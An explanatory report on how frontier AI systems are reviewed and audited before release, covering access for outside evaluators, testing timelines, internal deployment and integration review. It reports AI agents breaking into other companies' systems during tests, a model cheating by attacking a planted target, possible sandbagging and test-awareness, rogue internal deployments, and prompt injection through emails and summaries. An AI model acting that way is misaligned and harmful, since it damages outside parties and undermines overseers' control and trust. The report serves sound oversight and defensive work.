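# Reviewing large AI systems before rollout: integrations, target metrics and independent audit

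## What is a pre-deployment review, and what makes an audit independent?

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an AI system whose result can change whether or how a company puts that system to use. The company's own staff or outsiders may carry it out. An independent audit is narrower. An outside body with access to non-public evidence checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria. Leading developers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their models before release and often invite outsiders to test them too, but very little of this testing is an audit in this sense.

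A model is the network that a company trains on large quantities of data, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved during training. A system is the model together with everything the company builds around it: written instructions, filters, tools, data sources, memory and a user interface. The same model can behave quite differently in two systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that switching on one new tool or relaxing one filter can materially change how easily people misuse a system or how often it fails. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations nevertheless treated models as if they were chatbots. Testing the whole system is closer to real use, but harder. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*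 that results vary more each time the test widens, from model to system to several interacting systems.

### From checkpoint to general release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because the company published an account of the weeks before release. OpenAI made the first decisions while training was still under way. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

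By 1 September OpenAI had also concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, a model at the lower "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

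The next stage is internal deployment, when staff use the unreleased system for real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the conditions the company set for Astra: encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all use with tools, a first period of restricted use, and "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits. A version has to pass these evaluations before staff can use it. Internal use also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, staff with limited access to a model for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. A review that begins only at the public launch would come too late for failures like these.

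The company then gives access to outsiders it has chosen, either as testers or as business partners with a preview build, and largely sets the timetable. For an earlier model, o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys the safety practices of AI companies, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release.

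A limited release often comes before a general one, but with Astra the two overlapped because OpenAI restricted features as well as who had access. The general public was to get a version with cautious safeguards, while a small group of "alpha testers" got access for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to widen that group later.

OpenAI itself made the decision at each of these steps. Its April 2025 framework describes the formal process. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, which OpenAI says can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside testers have no vote in this process. The process may be changing, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety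 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework.

The need for review also continued after general release. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health test after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. A week later, still within four weeks of the launch, it added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

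### Testing and auditing

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or describing a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" to mean establishing whether a particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technology and claims, in which a qualified party gives assurance that the company's information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

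One of the Astra tests illustrates the difference. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the test infrastructure. A model that attacks the planted target is cheating. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. This is a rather informative evaluation, but OpenAI cautions that the absence of such attacks on two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

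An auditor would start with OpenAI's claim, based partly on this result, that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. The auditor would check whether the tests were run as the company describes and whether the tested checkpoint is the one customers now use. They would also ask how good the result had to be for release, who set that threshold, and whether the people who approved the release kept to it. For checks like these, Brundage and colleagues propose repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations, comparing the statistical behaviour of the audited model with that of the deployed one, and reading release checklists and decision records. They found that, as of December 2025, auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. However, they count a few early reviews as audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings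 deserve.

### Who reviews

The team that builds a system knows it best, but it also has a deadline to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety staff to narrow a review or approve a system early so that a launch can go ahead. A separate internal team is somewhat independent of the builders, but management can still disband it. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically written summary of press reports.

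Companies hire or invite outside organizations, from consulting firms to research nonprofits, to review their systems. Most of these reviewers have worked only by querying the model and reading a set of documents. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to work as embedded evaluators with access to some internal tools and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

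Public authorities also test models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have found problems that developers then fixed before release. But a government tester is not necessarily a regulator. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* recounts that, before GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026, the British institute could not check that the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI relied on its own testing campaigns and released the model. The institute had no power to delay the launch, so it was in much the same position as a private contractor.

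Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies and have governments accredit the auditors, set minimum standards and punish negligence. Their reason is that few governments can recruit and retain enough specialists to keep up with the technology's current pace.

### What outside assessors are for

"We worked with third parties" can mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions of third-party assessments in its 2025 report on members' practices, *Third-Party Assessments*.

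Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision. For example, if a company uses questions about laboratory procedure to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an assessor asks whether those questions test the step that would stop an attacker without the model's help.

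In a robustness assessment, the outsiders choose their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, to test whether the company's conclusion holds. Supplementation is closer to subcontracting, because the outsiders provide expertise or extra staff that the company lacks and focus less on judging its claims.

Readers therefore learn little from hearing that an outside laboratory took part in a launch unless the company also states the laboratory's role. Supplementation may greatly improve the company's tests without giving the public any check on them. Confirmation is the closest to auditing, although the forum explicitly excludes auditing practices and regulatory compliance from the scope of its report.

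The public learns the results of this work mainly from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests at release. Astra's covers resistance to manipulation, factual errors and health advice, among other topics. Although it is called a system card, many of its figures describe the model alone, because OpenAI ran many of the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in production. This is sensible, since the company wants the underlying model to behave acceptably even if a filter fails, but it means those scores don't directly measure the product. NPR also found that cards can contain little detail about how developers reached their results.

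A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries developed the format. A safety case begins with a claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and sets out the evidence, the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. It must include an argument for why its evidence is sufficient, whereas a system card can list good scores without one. Reviewers can then dispute particular steps in that argument. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

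### Three things to examine

A model's test scores leave out much of what decides whether its rollout goes well. A credible review would also cover the system's integrations, target metrics and rollout plan.

Integrations connect a system to whatever it gets information from or acts through, such as a mailbox, a database or another program. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still leak a customer's files once it can read email, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email.

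Target metrics are the numbers a system is trained to raise or that are used to decide whether a version launches. A model can do well on such a metric without serving people any better. For example, on the health test in Astra's card, longer answers can earn more points without being more useful, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length.

The rollout plan sets out which groups get the system, with what permissions and under what conditions. Sound results from a small, closely watched group can stop applying when the company opens the system to many more people, loosens a filter or builds an always-on agent from the same model.

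### The case for independence, and the case against

Brundage and colleagues, who support independent audits, accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many facts secret, since details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Much of the evidence also takes an expert to interpret. Publishing more would therefore not be enough, and someone the public can trust has to read the confidential material on its behalf.

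Their other argument is against companies "checking their own homework". A developer competes on capability and speed while deciding when its own product is too dangerous to sell. Even without bad faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under rules that let Boeing do much of the certification itself.

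An outside auditor may still not be independent, as the same paper shows with Enron, the energy company whose collapse exposed how badly auditors can fail when they depend on a few large clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, that no payment may depend on the findings, and that the evaluator must keep full editorial control. Current practice can fall short of these conditions. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* includes a warning that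 a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

Developers generally do not argue against outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits it with validating safety claims and guarding against blind spots. Their position, as the Frontier Model Forum puts it, is that outside review complements internal review but cannot replace it. Internal teams know the system and how it was developed. Repeating their tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets or require infrastructure that a company cannot safely share. Few outside organisations can do the work.

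Companies' inside knowledge is a good reason for them to keep testing their systems, but not for making them the final judges of the results. Secrecy is also a real constraint, but other industries have learned to manage it. Companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors and to the security specialists they pay to attack their networks. An AI company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises.

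The harder objection is that audits may be too slow. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and holding an extra review at each major release or serious incident. Nobody has yet shown that this works at the pace of a leading AI company. But launch dates are less fixed than the objection implies, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks when it judged its own safeguards too weak.

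## What do insiders see before a release that outsiders do not?

A company learns a great deal about a new model while only its own staff use it, and this period can last months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers could already work with the model, but its release was still months away.

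Staff also tend to use a different system from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often remove restrictions for internal work. Some researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may be allowed to read the company's private code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, and employees may be able to rewrite the system's instructions. An outsider who thoroughly tests the customer version will therefore learn rather little about what the same model does with these permissions.

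Staff sometimes find problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI staff found such problems in the model for long-running tasks whose internal use the company paused. Outside testers running similar evaluations would presumably have missed them too. The public knows about the episode because OpenAI chose to describe it, and OpenAI decided how much detail to give.

Employees may also form judgements that never reach the published documents. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reproduces the statement he made when he resigned in October 2026, in which he declared that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". This is his opinion of OpenAI and its competitors rather than a finding about one model, but few people had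 been closer to the evidence behind those reports.

### Who gets access, and to what

Four groups may use a model before the public does. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though terms vary by agreement.

| Group | What they can see | For how long | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The unreleased system in real work, often with fewer restrictions; some also see test results and release decisions | Often months | Normally only what the company approves |
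| Preview partners | How the system behaves in their own work | As long as the company allows | Depends on their agreement with the company |
| Government institutes | The model before release, in a few cases with its reasoning and some internal documents | Often about a week or less | Their own reports, which may come out after the release |
| External evaluators | Mostly the model's answers; a few see its reasoning or versions with fewer safeguards | From a few days to about three weeks | Often only text that the company has reviewed |

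In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, while selected organisations used it in a partner preview. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared they were at a disadvantage, since Anthropic had given access only to American organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute. Within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, but CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, reportedly had no access. Anthropic may have had good reasons for these choices, but it still decided who could form a first-hand opinion of the model.

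External evaluators can see more than partners do, if the company agrees. OpenAI gave some of GPT-5's assessors early checkpoints and selected results from its own tests. Assessors working on biology and cybersecurity could try the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading this can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready or intended for public release, and it provides deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation.

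OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors, who must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. The company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessors' own work product and the terms of the contract. One excerpt includes an exception for non-commercial research on a version already generally available. Under that agreement, a researcher could need OpenAI's permission to publish a finding the day before a launch but not the day after, if the public version behaves in the same way.

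Most evaluators have had much less access than GPT-5's assessors. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, the majority had the same public access as ordinary users, and only a select few had early access. Companies and evaluators typically agreed terms in confidential, one-off contracts. System cards often left out how the outside evaluators had worked, and some did not name them, so readers could not contact them to ask.

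They also found that outside assessments covered a system at only one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. The evaluators mostly studied models and paid comparatively little attention to how a company makes decisions about risk or whether its staff feel able to raise concerns. Insiders had the greatest advantage on those subjects, since an outsider cannot learn about them by asking the model questions.

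### Why using a preview is not auditing it

Partners in a preview want to get work done. Suppose a bank receives an unreleased model to look for flaws in the bank's software, and the model finds several. The bank has learned that the model is good at this task, but it has no duty to check whether the model also gives dangerous advice, or to repeat the work under less favourable conditions. It will report the problems it happens to notice. It cannot check the developer's records to see whether another partner had the same problem, or what result the developer required before release.

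A company tends to pick partners that are competent and have an interest in the relationship going well. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when millions of strangers, some with bad intentions, start using the system.

Experienced users can also misjudge a model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of people who had used the model. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

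METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because evidence from after the release supported it. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do the work in question, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a whole field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. A survey of the developer's own users is weak evidence, and a few favourable comments from preview partners can hardly be stronger.

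People with access to records can find things that no user would. After searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material to share with METR discovered in August that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

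The company then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had held the record of the January incident for about seven months, through the launch of Opus 4.6 and several outside reviews of the model, before anyone recognised what the record showed. Preview users could not have found it. Anthropic's staff found it because they were preparing records for an outsider to read, which suggests that a request for evidence can be useful even before the auditor opens the files.

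### How long outsiders get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures on outside testing. An AI model did much of the research, with human spot checks, and readers are advised to check important entries against the original sources. The list is incomplete because many developers never disclose how long their testers had. Most of the figures in the table below come from this list, but the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from METR and the one for Astra from NPR's reporting.

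| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
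| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

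In its 2025 report on o3, METR complained that it had done the work "over only three weeks". (OpenAI's system card said 15 days, which is the same period if the company was counting working days.) Three weeks now looks long, but review periods haven't shrunk steadily. METR had longer with Opus 5.5 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, a year and a half earlier. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models did shrink, from six weekdays for GPT-5.5 to four for Astra.

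The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators often need that long for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table released since the start of 2025, GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the launch, although its evaluation took three weeks.

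External testers may reach no finding if they have too little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one from Apollo.

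Even the published periods overstate how much testing is possible. Evaluators told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that this connection limits how many requests they can send. They soon reach the limit and then cannot run large evaluations before the launch. Some also said they now get days when they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these limits exist because the arrangement is voluntary and evaluators have to maintain good relations with the company.

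### Findings that arrive after the launch

Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after releasing the model. It defined sabotage as actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it judged the risk "very low but not negligible". METR published its review of that report on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

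METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the material that METR saw and the public did not: answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Some of the answers settled METR's doubts, while others revealed problems that readers of the public report could not have known about. For example, Anthropic said privately that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and that the published figure probably overstated the model's performance. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the others.

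METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections. Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better in them, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. The report also gave very little evidence of what the model could not do by itself, relying mainly on a small survey of employees.

METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That was a reasonable judgement in March, but it could not have helped anybody decide on 4 February whether to release the model, because it relied partly on evidence from after the release.

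METR's May review was also late in this sense. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models and, as METR (2026) pointed out, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had. Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, did cover an unreleased model. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported that the report assessed Mythos 5 and an internal system known as "Model 2", and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment, the kind of information that outsiders had mostly lacked.

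Outside opinions on the August report took two to three months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They based it only on the internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

A second review followed on 5 November, this time with extensive access to other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, but METR gave this opinion sixteen weeks after 15 July.

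METR published one finding on time, a summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that appeared on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. For this much narrower review, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds or assess whether the model was well aligned. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

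Reviewers with deeper access may see evidence they cannot publish. On the same day as its November review, METR released a wider study of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

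Government testers have also had problems with timing. The UK's AI Security Institute found a serious flaw in an earlier configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the institute could not check the final safeguards. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision. He conceded that the updated safeguards might well hold, and that OpenAI had further protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

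The dispute was therefore about the institute losing sight of the system when its opinion would have mattered most, not about whether GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The institute's published account of the next major model came even later. The Next Web reported the institute's findings on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, more than three weeks after OpenAI began the release. The institute may have told OpenAI much earlier, but customers deciding whether to adopt Astra in its first weeks did not have the report.

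### Is release too late for a first outside look?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by interfering with the company's research. In METR's view, testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars or toys, but it cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have to take precautions long before any product exists.

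METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which can still prevent harm by outside users. It also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their next models would be able to do. It called for better security and monitoring, public policies on internal use, and much stronger whistleblower protection. METR acknowledged that disclosure can conflict with security, since thieves have less reason to target a model they haven't heard of.

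In a July 2026 post that Axios quoted, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He thinks a capable model with bad goals would already do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing while a model is still in training.

Release mostly remains the dividing line in law. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws on advanced AI, and a proposed US federal act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal deployment.

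The scope of the rules is often unclear. The AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but its definition of entering service includes a company's own use. To keep the exemption, a company might describe a system that does daily work as research. The proposed federal act has no means of enforcement until a developer gives outsiders access. California and New York address internal use, but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined.

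Kwon and Casper also object that the rules rely on checks at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Staff can retrain a system on private data or connect it to another system without anything resembling a launch. The EU requires a new assessment after a significant change in capabilities, but the company decides which changes are significant. California requires quarterly summaries of internal use but does not define which changes need reporting between summaries.

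Users, researchers and journalists soon notice how a public product behaves, but they cannot observe an internal system. Under the federal proposal, officials could demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. California's confidential summaries do not include the underlying test data, and nobody independently verifies them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can read monitoring data in real time.

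Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to test whether companies would permit an earlier outside review and whether it could work without a finished product. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with them what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that they had no right to veto. The pilot examined the companies and was not tied to any launch.

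METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. The finding supports reviewing models before release, because the risk existed whether or not any of them reached a customer.

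The pilot is weaker evidence that companies will accept real scrutiny. Any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company began the process and withdrew. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some decisions. It had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

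Four months after the pilot, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Independent analysis took longer. On 28 July METR described the access outside investigators would need after an incident of this kind. It published its investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony on the incident that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September.

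This is strong evidence that harm can come before release, since the attack took place during a test. It is weaker evidence for moving outside tests earlier, the remedy some evaluators prefer. Earlier outside tests would not necessarily have prevented an incident that arose from testing, and more tests of dangerous capabilities could even create more occasions for one. Prompt access to the records of internal tests and use would probably have helped outsiders more. The Hugging Face attack came to light quickly because its victim noticed it and spoke up. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 also affected a real outside system, but it stayed unnoticed in the company's transcripts until August.

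## What should a review of a system's integrations check?

A review of integrations should check what the whole system can access, what it can do there without a person's approval, and whether testers examined the version people use. A model on its own only produces output such as text. The surrounding software turns some of that output into actions, for example by opening a file, changing a customer's record or sending a message, so each new connection can increase the harm the same model can do.

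### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion by treating one part of a company's technology as if it stood for the whole. They describe four such errors, and in each the auditor may be right about what they examined. These errors are easy to make because the easiest parts to examine are often not the riskiest.

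Auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved product is an error called "portfolio blindness". A leading developer runs many systems at once, including versions adapted for particular customers and less restricted tools for its own staff. An auditor may be right that the public chatbot is well controlled, but it would be a mistake to read that finding as a judgement on the whole company.

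"Configuration drift" happens when the settings around the model change after an audit. For example, a company might pass an audit with its best model answering every question, then later send some users to a cheaper model at busy times. The audit then doesn't cover the system those users get. The same problem can exist from the start if the auditor tests a rehearsal copy that never matched the live system.

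Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For example, a company might use one assistant to summarise customers' complaints and another to issue refunds based on the summaries. Testers find that each works properly. Then a customer writes a complaint that includes an instruction to pay out a large sum. The first assistant copies the instruction into its summary, and the second pays the money. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system's risk low even when the model inside it has worrying abilities.

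The last error is to assume that strong product security means strong security everywhere. A company may check every customer's identity and watch closely for abuse, yet keep the trained model on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about. A review of integrations should therefore include the connections that give staff and internal programs access to the model itself.

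### From an inventory to a worst case

The review starts with a list of every integration, including those customers never see, such as logging services, suppliers' tools and test environments. The company should draw up this list from the live system's settings, because design documents go out of date. The reviewer can then compare the list with the accounts and access keys the company has issued to the system, since a key with no matching entry means the list is incomplete.

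For each integration, the reviewer records what the system can read, change or send, and who else can put text where the system will read it. A language model receives instructions and information in the same form and can treat one as the other, so any text that an outsider can write, such as an incoming email or a web page, is untrusted input.

Next, the reviewer traces paths through the list. An outsider can steal data through a path that combines untrusted input, private data and a way out of the company. Removing any one of these prevents theft through that path, although the outsider may still be able to cause damage.

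The reviewer then looks for the worst action the system could take without human approval. The reviewer should assume that the model will fail, whether through an attack, a mistake or a misunderstood request. Brundage and colleagues give the permanent deletion of critical files as an example of harm an AI system may cause unintentionally. This can happen without an attacker if the system has permission to delete files and there is no working backup. For each action, the reviewer should ask how much harm it could do, whether staff could undo it and how soon anyone would notice.

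Testing the assembled system makes sense only after this, when the reviewer knows which paths deserve the time. Testers can plant an instruction in an email and a fake customer record in the database, and see whether the record leaves the company. They should also test the limits without the model by attempting a forbidden action directly, such as sending a message the system is supposed to block. If the message goes out, the limit isn't enforced, even if it is written in the assistant's instructions.

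Before launch, someone has to confirm that the live system has the same model version, instructions, filters, connected tools and permissions that the testers recorded. It is better to automate this check, because the company can then repeat it every day.

Finally, the review should list the changes that will reopen it. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse or be downgraded when one of them changes materially. For integrations, the list would include new connections, new permissions and weaker filters. It should also include any change that lets outsiders write to something the system already reads, which is easy to overlook because the AI system itself hasn't changed.

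### An office assistant with 12 integrations

Consider an invented company whose office assistant has the permissions in this table.

| Integration | What the assistant may do | Can outsiders' text get in? | Most sensitive data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read messages, save drafts | Yes | No |
| Calendar | Read events, add events for staff | Yes, in invitations | No |
| News feed | Read | Yes | No |
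| Shared drive | Read, edit and delete files | Yes, in saved attachments | No |
| Support tickets | Read, add internal notes | Yes | No |
| Meeting transcripts | Read | Yes, when outsiders speak | No |
| Staff chat | Read and post | No | No |
| Task list | Read, add and close tasks | No | No |
| Code repository | Read, propose changes | No | No |
| Customer database | Read | No | Yes |
| Personnel records | Read | No | Yes |
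| Accounts | Read, prepare payments for approval | Yes, in invoices | Yes |

What the assistant reads in one integration can affect what it does in any of the other 11, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of source and destination. The order matters because an email that causes the assistant to open a personnel record is a different risk from a personnel record that ends up in an email. There are 1,320 paths through three different integrations.

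No reviewer can test all of these paths properly, so reviewers have to rank them by possible harm. Seven of the integrations can take in text from outsiders, and three hold the most sensitive data. The accounts system is in both groups, so leaving out its pairing with itself gives 7 × 3 − 1 = 20 pairs. These 20 rank first. The reviewer might then add the six pairs that lead from another source of outside text to the shared drive, where the assistant can delete files.

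With these permissions, the assistant cannot send anything out of the company by itself. It could if it had web search, because search terms go to the search provider. A hostile email might still get it to post salaries in the staff chat, delete a folder of shared files, or put private data into a draft that a hurried employee sends. These would be serious failures, but the salaries would stay inside the company unless a person sent them out, and staff could restore the files from a backup.

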